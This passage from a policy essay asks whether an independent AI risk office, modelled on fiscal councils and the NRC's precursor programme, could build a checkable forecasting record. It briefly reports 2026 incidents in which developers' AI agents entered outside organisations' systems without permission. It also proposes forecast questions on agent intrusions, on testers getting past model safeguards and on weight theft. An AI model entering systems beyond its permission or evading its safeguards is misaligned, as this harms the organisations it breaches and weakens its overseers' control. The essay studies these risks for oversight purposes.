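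Such a question bears on the dispute only if the answer would change the sceptic's estimate. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and sees a 10 per cent chance of some event by 2030 that would raise that estimate to 0.6 per cent. If the event does not happen, the estimate has to fall to about 0.07 per cent, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.067 ≈ 0.12). Even if the event does happen, the sceptic's estimate will still be far below 20 per cent.

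For an AI risk office, the most valuable result in 2030 would be a link between forecasters' accuracy over five to eight years and their views about the long run, which the institute intends to look for. If the more accurate forecasters have higher estimates of AI risk, that would be a reason to give those estimates more weight. But the link would still be a correlation between accuracy on some questions and a belief about another, in a small group of people who volunteered for months of work.

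### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The tournament also tried a way to score forecasts about 2100 without waiting until then. Participants gave their own probabilities and predicted what other participants would say. Those predictions could be checked as soon as the forecasts were in, and the people who came closest earned rewards. The institute calls skill at predicting other people's forecasts "intersubjective accuracy".

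The reasoning behind the method is that a forecaster who expects others to look for the truth can best predict their answers by looking for it too. Predicting others' answers well also requires understanding arguments that one rejects. The institute was testing this skill as an early indicator of whose long-range forecasts are reliable. The participants who were best at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

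That is weak evidence that the lower probabilities are right, because forecasters who give low estimates can get good marks simply because most of the group does the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine of ten forecasters put a risk at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 3 per cent. If all ten assume that others think much as they do, the nine will predict the group's median almost perfectly and the tenth will do badly. The marks would be the same if the true risk were 3 per cent.

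The olympiad question shows the problem in a case where the outcome is known. A superforecaster who guessed that other superforecasters would put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at a few per cent would have been right about their forecasts, but AI systems then reached the gold-medal standard.

The scores also depend on who takes part. According to a comment on the tournament announcement that quotes the full report, about 42 per cent of the experts but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is common. Inviting a different mix of people would have changed the median that participants had to predict, and perhaps the kind of person who scored best.

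An AI risk office would have a further reason to avoid this method. Scoring the office on how well it predicted developers' own risk figures would reward it for thinking as developers do, but its purpose is to produce an independent estimate. Mutual prediction is more useful inside the office. Two teams that never meet could each estimate a risk and predict the other's estimate. A large error in either prediction would show that one team had evidence or an assumption that the other lacked.

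### How the nuclear regulator uses near-accidents

Near-accidents are real events, so judging opinions against them avoids the circularity of judging opinions against other opinions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined near-accidents systematically for more than four decades. In 1978, a review committee recommended that the NRC make more use of operating experience in assessing risk. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island followed in March 1979, and that summer the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

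The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure:

1. Plant owners must by law report certain events, such as an emergency shutdown with complications or the failure of a safety system. Idaho National Laboratory screens these reports, 100 to 200 a year recently, and discards about 85 per cent.
2. An NRC analyst enters what went wrong into the regulator's risk model of that plant and calculates how likely damage to the reactor core then was.
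3. If the chance is at least one in a million, the event normally counts as a precursor. At one in 1,000 it is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.
4. The owner has 30 days to dispute the analysis, and the NRC then publishes it.
5. The NRC uses what it learned to improve its risk models, for example where two parts failed for the same reason or operators found an unexpected way to recover.

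The hypothetical broken generator from an earlier section added a risk of 18 in a million, so it would count as a precursor even though the plant never needed it.

In 2024 plant owners filed 165 reports, of which 24 survived screening and nine proved to be precursors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). An inspection found a tenth precursor at a plant that had not reported the fault. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had cracked nozzles and damage to the head of the reactor vessel. The plant had also been on the list in 1980, 1981 and 1985.

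A long record of accident precursors can be used to estimate how many accidents to expect. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, counts precursors from 1969 to 2005. Sorting them into probability bands and assigning each the lowest value in its band gives a minimum for the estimate.

| Chance of core damage, given the event | Events | Minimum number of expected accidents |
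|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 3 | 0.300 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 0.001 |
| Total | 262 | about 0.36 |

One accident, Three Mile Island, damaged a reactor core in those years, which is compatible with the total but does not confirm it. The regulator can learn from 262 events instead of one, but three of them supply 84 per cent of the minimum. Similarly, two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The estimate therefore depends on judging a few severe events correctly.

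Another weakness is that analysts calculate the chance of core damage with a model rather than observing it. A good record on precursors is therefore much better evidence for the model's early steps, such as how often generators fail, than for its last ones.

The programme also leaves out security incidents. It was designed for equipment failures and human error, whereas much of the danger that SB 53 describes comes from people who intend harm. Near-accidents may also narrow what analysts look for. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", and consider it especially serious for AI because many possible harms have been neither observed nor imagined. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses.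 Similarly, US insurers already estimate what they would lose in hypothetical terrorist attacks that the government describes to them. The proposal would widen the list of dangers but also produce more forecasts that may never resolve.

### What an office could have forecast about 2026

AI developers had their own near-accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, in the incident that METR investigated. At the end of that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations since April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. None of these incidents was a catastrophe under SB 53.

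An office writing in January 2026 could not have named the organisations or the month. It could have asked whether any frontier developer would disclose that year that its AI agents had entered an outside system without permission. Suppose one forecaster had expected such events once every ten years, a rate of 0.1 a year, and another had expected one a year. If events arrive at a steady rate, the likelihood ratio after x events in t years is

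(1 ÷ 0.1)^x × e^(−(1 − 0.1) × t)

The five cases had shared causes, so it is safer to count them as two events, one for each company. Over the first nine months of the year, the likelihood ratio is then 100 × 0.51, or about 51 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. If all five were independent, it would be about 51,000 to 1. Either way, nine months of intrusions would have been enough to show which of these two forecasters was closer, whereas it would take centuries to do the same for two offices that differ tenfold about a 1 per cent catastrophe risk.

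That question is easy to choose in hindsight, but in January an office would have had to pick it from dozens of plausible ones, most of which would have resolved as "no". A fair record would include them all, so the office would have to publish its list in advance.

Late disclosure can also distort scores. Anthropic's first cases went back to April but became public on 30 July. A question that closed on 30 June would have resolved as "no" although the event had already happened, and a forecast of 5 per cent would have scored very well. The office would have to revise its scores when late reports came in, as statisticians do with the national accounts.

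Raw counts can also penalise a developer for searching its logs thoroughly, because it will find more incidents than one that does not. Participants in the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe also worried that developers publicise good results and leave out failures. The NRC limits this problem with a legal duty to report and inspectors, who found the unreported fault in 2024. California now requires incident reports but has no resident inspectors at AI companies.

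The harder problem is how much weight to give each incident. The NRC calculates this with its plant models. No comparable model exists for an AI agent inside another company's network, so an office could not say whether the Hugging Face incident had one chance in 100 or one in 100,000 of becoming a billion-dollar disaster. It could grade incidents more crudely, by how long the agent went unnoticed, whether the developer or the victim noticed first, and whether the developer could stop the agent at once. Those grades would show whether control over agents was getting better or worse, but not how likely a catastrophe was.

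### Testing one link of a risk model

Laboratory experiments can safely test some of the links that a scenario model multiplies together, so an office does not always have to wait for incidents. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested how much AI helps people with no laboratory training, a question that most models of biological risk depend on. Some of the 153 novices had help from AI models of mid-2025 and the rest had none. On the main endpoint, 5.2 per cent of those with AI help succeeded, against 6.6 per cent of those without it.

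Those figures fit 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. With so few successes, a standard calculation puts the ratio of the two success rates anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the AI models might have made success much less likely or nearly three times as likely. If one risk scorer had forecast no effect before the trial and another had forecast that AI help would double the success rate, the result would favour the first scorer by only about 2.6 to 1, when each is allowed the underlying success rate that best fits its forecast.

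Still, one summer's experiment of this kind provides more evidence than ten catastrophe-free years, and an office could commission others, though they would have to be larger. In the earlier example of a three-step attack, the capability threshold was a rise in first-step success from 20 to 24 per cent. A trial would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual standard of significance. It would need about 200 in each group to detect a rise from 20 to 32 per cent.

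The number of volunteers a trial needs depends on the endpoint it measures. If AI help improves success by a fifth, from 6.6 to 7.9 per cent, a trial needs some 6,000 people in each group to detect it. If researchers instead measure a step that half the volunteers complete without help, the same proportional improvement takes success from 50 to 60 per cent, and fewer than 400 people in each group are enough. But results on an easier step are weaker evidence of whether anyone could finish the whole task.

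Even a large trial would leave gaps in the risk model. It would cover novices, while the most dangerous attackers may already have training. It would also cover only the AI models that existed when it began. Developers have replaced the mid-2025 models, and there seems to have been no similar public trial of 2026 models. An office would have to forecast a new model's effect from its test scores, which Jackson and colleagues warn do not translate cleanly into the inputs of a risk model. But the office could treat that translation as a forecast and publish the effect it expected before each trial began. A few trials would then show whether its way of reading test scores worked.

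### Ten questions for a two-year record

The list below uses all of this except mutual prediction. Every question could resolve by October 2028. The numerical limits are illustrative, and the office would set the actual ones before anyone made a forecast.

| | Question | What settles it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will California's first published summary of critical safety incidents cover more than 20? | The Office of Emergency Services, from 2027 | How often things go wrong |
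| 2 | During 2027, will an agent belonging to a frontier developer enter an outside organisation's systems without permission? | Developers' reports, with marks reopened a year later | Control over agents |
| 3 | If so, will the developer notice the first case within seven days? | The developer's logs | Monitoring |
| 4 | Will testers get past a named model's safeguards in more than 1 in 100 attempts in its first month? | The office's own tests | Safeguards when new |
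| 5 | Will they do so six months later, using methods published since? | The same tests, updated | How fast attackers adapt |
| 6 | Will novices with a 2027 model succeed at least one and a half times as often as novices without it? | A randomised trial on a step that about half complete unaided | AI help at one step |
| 7 | When the office reruns a developer's dangerous-capability tests, will any result differ by more than 10 percentage points? | The office's reruns | The developer's evidence |
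| 8 | Will a signatory of the EU Code reach its next capability tier within the dates it forecast? | Its reports to the European Commission | Speed of AI progress |
| 9 | Will a court or government agency attribute an attack costing over 100 million dollars partly to an AI model? | Official statements and judgments | Harm one-tenth the size of SB 53's limit |
| 10 | Will a frontier developer confirm that someone has stolen a model's weights? | Incident reports | A route around all safeguards |

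The developer would answer the same questions, and the office would publish both sets of forecasts before any outcome was known. Suppose the office puts question 2 at 80 per cent and the developer at 30. If the event happens, the office's Brier score is 0.04 and the developer's 0.49. Comparing two forecasters on identical questions removes the advantage of picking easy ones only if neither chooses the questions, so an outside body, perhaps the legislature's own research service, would have to choose them.

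Ten answers can separate two forecasters only if their forecasts differ widely. If the office says 80 per cent every time, the developer says 40, and the true chance is 80, it takes about nine independent questions on average to reach 20-to-1 evidence in the office's favour. If the forecasts are 70 and 50 per cent, and the office is again right, it takes about 36. The office could get more answers by asking questions 4 to 8 about each of several developers, but one fast year for the whole industry would affect many of those answers together, as it did with the four AI results in the tournament.

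A forecaster that won this contest by a wide margin would have shown that it understood how often agents escape control, how well safeguards last and how much AI helps beginners. But its catastrophe figure would also depend on how often an intrusion turns into a disaster, which the ten questions do not test. Showing that a probability is below r takes about 3 ÷ r trials without a failure, so showing that fewer than one intrusion in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe would take about 3,000 harmless intrusions, or 600 years at five intrusions a year.

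Question 9 comes closest to the catastrophe itself, but using 100-million-dollar attacks to estimate the frequency of billion-dollar ones still requires an assumption about how much rarer attacks become as damage grows. Suppose the office correctly forecasts one 100-million-dollar attack every two years. If attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, a billion-dollar attack will happen about once every six years, but if they become 100 times rarer, it will happen once every 200 years. Two offices could therefore give the same accurate forecasts on all ten questions and still publish catastrophe estimates that differ about thirtyfold.

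## What independent fiscal scorers achieve, and whether it depends on checked forecasts

An AI risk office could build a good record on intrusions, safeguards and laboratory trials and still have no record on catastrophes. Whether it would be worth creating depends on why fiscal councils are worth having. They may help because they keep correcting their forecasts against outcomes, or because someone other than the government produces the estimates. Governments want these councils, and the IMF's *Fiscal rules foster stability as spending pressures grow* (2025) counts 54 of them, up from 39 at the end of 2016.

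### Official forecasts with and without a council

Each year, members of the European Union send Brussels a forecast of their economies and budgets. In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) compared the forecasts of 27 countries with what actually happened. For the primary balance (revenue minus all spending except interest), they had about 250 yearly forecasts from countries without a fiscal council and 100 from countries with one. Forecasts from countries with a council were on average less optimistic by about 0.7 per cent of GDP. For economic growth, the difference was only a little over 0.1 percentage points.

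These averages compare different countries, so Beetsma and colleagues also ran a regression that compares each country with its own past and removes effects common to all countries in a given year. The estimate for the primary balance hardly changed, at a reduction of 0.74 per cent of GDP, but its standard error was 0.53, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 1.8 points to an increase of 0.3. The evidence on accuracy is a little stronger. With a council, the typical forecast error, in either direction, was about 1.1 per cent of GDP smaller, a cut of roughly two-thirds, although in the baseline regression this is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

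The clearest result in that study is that stricter fiscal rules, the numerical limits that governments set on their own deficits and debts, were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts, perhaps because optimism is the easiest way to meet a limit on paper. Developers would have the same incentive under a legal limit on AI risk. *Overoptimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules* suggests that independent forecasters reduce optimism in budget forecasts most when a country is breaching the EU's deficit cap of 3 per cent of GDP.

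*Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?* (Beetsma, Busse and colleagues, 2022), a later study with more years of data, found that the average budget error across the 27 countries was close to zero, so there was no general optimism for councils to remove. Greece's projections were too optimistic by 2 per cent of GDP on average, and Luxembourg's were too pessimistic by 1.75 per cent. Where a council existed, budgets turned out better than projected by about 0.6 per cent of GDP, which is also a forecasting error, though one that lenders prefer. Councils that produced or checked the growth forecast made no clear difference as a group, but those that also attracted a lot of press attention did. Because councils change so little from year to year, the researchers had to drop the comparison of each country with its own past to get these results, and they advise caution for that reason.

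The main weakness of this research is that countries that create councils differ from those that do not. A government that wants to control its deficit may set up a council and also start forecasting honestly, when it would have forecast honestly without the council. Comparing a country with its own past removes permanent differences between countries, but not a change of attitude that came at the same time as the council. Beetsma and colleagues looked in 2018 for an instrument, a factor that makes a country more likely to adopt a council but does not otherwise affect its forecasts, and found none. EU law pushed many countries into creating councils after 2011, but this is not a clean natural experiment because the push came during a debt crisis, when governments were changing much else and unusually bad forecasts were likely to improve anyway.

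*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) compares changes in forecast errors across 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019, using differences in when countries adopted councils. It finds that errors in growth, revenue and spending forecasts fell after a council began work. This is the strongest design of the group, but it still assumes that errors in adopting and non-adopting countries would have followed parallel trends without the councils.

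All these studies examine forecasts of totals. None tests whether a council improves the estimate for a single measure, which is the closest counterpart to a score for one AI model. The studies also judge councils by comparing forecasts with outcomes, which nobody could do for AI risk offices even if 50 countries had one.

### What the OBR is worth to lenders and MPs

The largest claimed benefit of the OBR is lower interest on government debt. In *The OBR*, the Resolution Foundation's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) estimate that arrangements like Britain's save the government 37 to 55 billion pounds a year. Studies suggest that effective fiscal rules with an independent monitor lower a government's borrowing cost by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, and the Foundation multiplies that by the government's entire gross debt, about 3.1 trillion pounds.

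The range of 1.2 to 1.8 points matches the estimate in *Fiscal Rules and Government Financing Costs* (Afonso and Jalles, 2019), which the Foundation cites. Afonso and Jalles measured the effect of fiscal rules on the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower, in 53 countries from 1980 to 2016. They also found that spreads are lower when a body outside government monitors the rules, but the 1.2 to 1.8 points are the effect of the rules themselves. Britain had fiscal rules before it had the OBR, so the OBR's contribution is only the difference that independent monitoring made. If that were a tenth of the total (an invented share), the saving would be about 4 to 5 billion pounds a year. *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, 2025), which the Foundation also cites, links lower spreads to rules with a set procedure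 for getting back within the limit, and attributes better compliance to councils. Countries with strong finances may also find it easier to adopt rules.

The Foundation also cites the "mini-budget" of September 2022, when the government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast and its borrowing costs jumped. Lenders learned of the tax cuts and the missing forecast at the same time, so the episode cannot show how much each mattered.

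The Treasury Committee based its favourable verdict on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) on 27 written submissions and four hearings, and published it on 23 September as *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) reports that it rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence, and found that calls for reform often come from people who want room to spend more. This is good evidence that the OBR has kept Parliament's trust through a bad year. It is weaker evidence of how much the OBR improves policy, and the committee has a statutory role in protecting the OBR's independence.

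### Five ways a council could help

A council could produce these benefits in several ways, and they do not all depend on outcomes.

| What the council does | Does it need outcomes? |
|---|---|
| Takes the number out of the scored party's hands | No, though only outcomes would reveal a bias of the council's own |
| Makes the scored party show its assumptions | No |
| Informs legislators before they vote | Not at the time, but the figure has to be better than a guess |
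| Reassures lenders | Partly, because lenders need a reason to believe it |
| Learns from its errors | Yes |

Curtice and colleagues recall that before the OBR existed, people suspected the Treasury of adjusting its forecasts to reach the result it wanted. Moving the forecast out of the Treasury ends that practice immediately. The 2018 study by Beetsma and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on budget forecasts than on growth forecasts, and plausibly attributes this to the government's near-monopoly on detailed budget information. Many private forecasters predict growth, so a government that strays far from them stands out. An AI developer has at least as strong a monopoly on its own risk figures.

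Readers can criticize assumptions as soon as they are public. If a developer treats the steps of an attack as independent when they all depend on the same skill, a competent reader can object before any attack happens. A council can also influence policy without any power over it. The discussion paper *Fiscal Councils* presents a model in which a council reduces deficits only by helping the public judge the quality of fiscal policy, which brings politicians' incentives closer to voters'. This works only if the council's information is good. A confident figure that is no better than a guess could leave legislators worse informed than before.

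The timing of the benefits helps show which of these matters most. Taking the number away from the government should improve forecasts almost at once, whereas learning and reputation should improve them only after several years of results. Metz and colleagues found that growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts only after four to five. They attribute this to reputation and accountability, arguing that governments forecast more carefully once they expect continued scrutiny. Four or five years also provide four or five sets of accounts to compare with forecasts. The delay suggests that at least part of the benefit depends on checking forecasts against outcomes, although new councils also need time to hire staff and learn the budget.

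### Figures that people use without checking

People already rely on some official fiscal figures that nobody checks against outcomes, so fiscal policy can help test whether such checks are necessary. The most common example is the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for bills that never pass. Congressional drafters rewrite legislation to get better estimates.

The OBR's verdicts on the government's fiscal rules influence policy without being tested against results. Chancellors adjust their plans to get a favourable forecast for the target year, and the government then changes the rule before the result is known. According to City AM's newspaper report *Made to be broken?*, Richard Hughes, the former OBR chair, told MPs that fiscal rules had lasted less than two years on average and that no fiscal mandate had survived long enough to be measured against the recorded result.

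The OBR's 50-year projections are harder still to check. The OBR is 16 years old, so none of them has run even a third of its course, and they assume policies that governments will certainly change. People do not rely on them much, though. Several witnesses praised the report that contains them, but the Treasury Committee had to ask the government to make time to debate it in Parliament. The committee also wants a new ten-year forecast, which would have no bearing on the fiscal rules.

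Bill scores and verdicts on fiscal rules get far more attention than 50-year projections, although nobody properly checks any of the three. This is apparently because budget procedure attaches consequences to the first two. A legislature could therefore make an AI risk figure influential by law, even with no record of checked forecasts to support it, but that would not make the figure accurate.

Legislators probably accept CBO's scores of bills that never pass because the office uses many of the same models to forecast budget totals, and those forecasts are checked every year.

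Even in budgeting, a record of checked forecasts lends only limited credibility to other estimates. Suppose the OBR assumes that the economy will grow by 1.5 per cent a year over 50 years when the true trend is 1 per cent. The economy would end up 22 per cent smaller than projected. If growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and each year is independent, it would typically take about 24 years of outcomes to give 20-to-1 evidence for the lower trend. Yearly checks therefore test the long projection, but slowly. CBO also underestimated the cost of the electric vehicle tax credit early on, despite its record on totals.

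Legislators may also accept unchecked figures because a later budget can repair most errors. Curtice and colleagues compare the OBR to a football referee, who gives the game credibility. Both sides need impartial decisions, even if some are wrong. An AI risk office with the power to approve releases could not count on the same tolerance, but an office that used its figures only to decide which models needed more testing might be able to.

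### Whether an AI risk office would have a checked core

The two-year questions proposed in the previous section could give an AI risk office a core set of forecasts to check against outcomes. Some of the quantities they test, such as how much AI helps novices, would feed directly into the office's catastrophe estimates, as health spending does into CBO's bill scores.

The link would be weaker, because the checks would cover only the early steps. In the earlier example of a three-step attack, suppose that a trial has confirmed the first success rate (20 per cent) and the office's record supports the second (25 per cent), but the third is an expert's guess and could be anything from 1 to 25 per cent. With two attempts a year, the yearly chance of a successful attack is then somewhere between

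2 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.1 per cent and 2 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 2.5 per cent.

Even perfect accuracy on the first two steps would not narrow that 25-fold range. The office could deserve its reputation for forecasting incidents and still mislead people who trusted its catastrophe estimates for that reason. The forecasting tournament also gives reason for doubt, because accuracy on its short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks.

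The office could limit the problem by publishing, with each figure, which inputs its record had tested and how much the untested ones could change the result. Readers would then see that the evidence for the first two steps was good and that the result depended mostly on the third.

### Independence without outcomes

The law protects the OBR in several ways, including by requiring the Treasury Committee's consent before the government can appoint or dismiss any of the OBR's three committee members. George Osborne, the Chancellor who set it up, said he wanted to leave "absolutely no doubt" about its independence. Its funding is less secure, because it has to negotiate its budget out of the Treasury's own allocation. Curtice and colleagues found that only five of the 35 national councils in the OECD bargain for funds as ordinary departments do. The Dutch council has about three times as many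 staff as the OBR and the Belgian one twice as many, although Britain is much larger than either country. With more staff, the OBR could do more analysis itself and depend less on the departments it assesses.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that such protections matter. *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* lists operational independence from politics among the key features of effective councils. Beetsma and colleagues tried in 2018 to measure the separate effects of legal independence and protected budgets, but could not tell which features made a difference. The case for independence therefore rests largely on reasoning about incentives.

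One view is that independence matters more when there are no outcomes to check forecasts against. If a government took control of its fiscal council, the forecasts would become too optimistic and the accounts would show it within a few years. But a risk office controlled by an AI developer could put every model's risk at one in a million and have a perfect record for decades. Its results wouldn't reveal the capture, so the law would have to prevent it through rules on appointments, funding and staff moving to and from AI companies.

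The opposing view is that independence would merely protect an unaccountable opinion, because it removes the scored party's bias without adding the knowledge that AI risk estimates mostly lack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the concerned and sceptical groups' estimates of existential risk from AI differed more than 160-fold. Whoever appointed the office's members could therefore largely decide its figures by choosing from one group or the other. Appointments to a fiscal council matter much less because forecasters differ less about budgets. The OBR's borrowing forecast for 2024–25, for example, was close to the outside average. AI risk officials with secure terms could also publish the same mistaken figure for years without any event exposing the error.

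The second view seems right about a single figure with legal force, and the first seems right about who should produce the evidence behind it. An independent office can run its own tests, demand a developer's assumptions and publish both without anyone having to trust its opinion on the last step. For that opinion, the office would need members who disagree, and it should publish their separate estimates. Fiscal councils are moving slowly in this direction. Curtice and colleagues want more members on the OBR's committee, noting that 73 per cent of the OECD councils with collective leadership have five or more. The Bank of England's interest rate committee has nine, including four from outside the Bank.

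Outside experts can also hold a scorer to account by reviewing its work. The OECD argues that "independence requires accountability", and its 2014 principles call for such experts to evaluate councils. They can examine methods, staff and access to data without waiting for any forecast to resolve. At the OBR, procedure already seems to count for more than accuracy. Hughes kept his job after the OBR underestimated borrowing by 65 billion pounds, but resigned over a website error.

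### A ban on advice and a fixed timetable

CBO makes no policy recommendations, and the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* describes the OBR as a referee that the government is free to disagree with. The OECD (2024), by contrast, argues that fiscal councils should act as "fiscal advocates" and help democracies face their budget problems.

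A ban on advice keeps people from suspecting that the office chose its number to support a recommendation. Fiscal councils can answer that suspicion by pointing to their forecasting record. An AI risk office that campaigned for a pause in AI development and then published a high figure could not, because no outcome would show that the figure was honest. The ban would therefore help this office more than it helps CBO. It would also be harder to follow, since publishing a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe is close to advising against the model's release. The ban should at least allow conditional forecasts, which give a developer an estimate of what a safeguard would achieve and leave the decision to others.

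The OBR must by law publish its forecasts twice in each financial year, and its evaluation and sustainability reports once a year. A timetable like this stops a government from holding back a bad forecast, whether or not anyone can check the forecast later. It has drawbacks, though. Curtice and colleagues report that the OBR used to announce the dates of its forecast rounds with the Treasury, which led to speculation about what each round contained. They also report that it did not publish the full timetable before the 2026 spring statement. They prefer something closer to the Dutch system, in which the council publishes a forecast in spring and a draft in August, while ministers are still deciding on the September budget.

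AI developers release models when they are ready, so an AI risk office could not rely on a calendar alone. The law could require a preliminary risk estimate a set number of weeks before each release, while the developer could still change the safeguards. It could also require a yearly estimate for all models together.

Regular publication would also let readers check the estimates for consistency without waiting for a catastrophe. Ten years without one should barely change an estimate of one in 1,000 if nothing else changes. If the office cut its estimate by a third every year, it would have to cite other evidence, such as better safeguards or new test results. If it could not, readers would know that either the first figure or the later ones were poorly supported.
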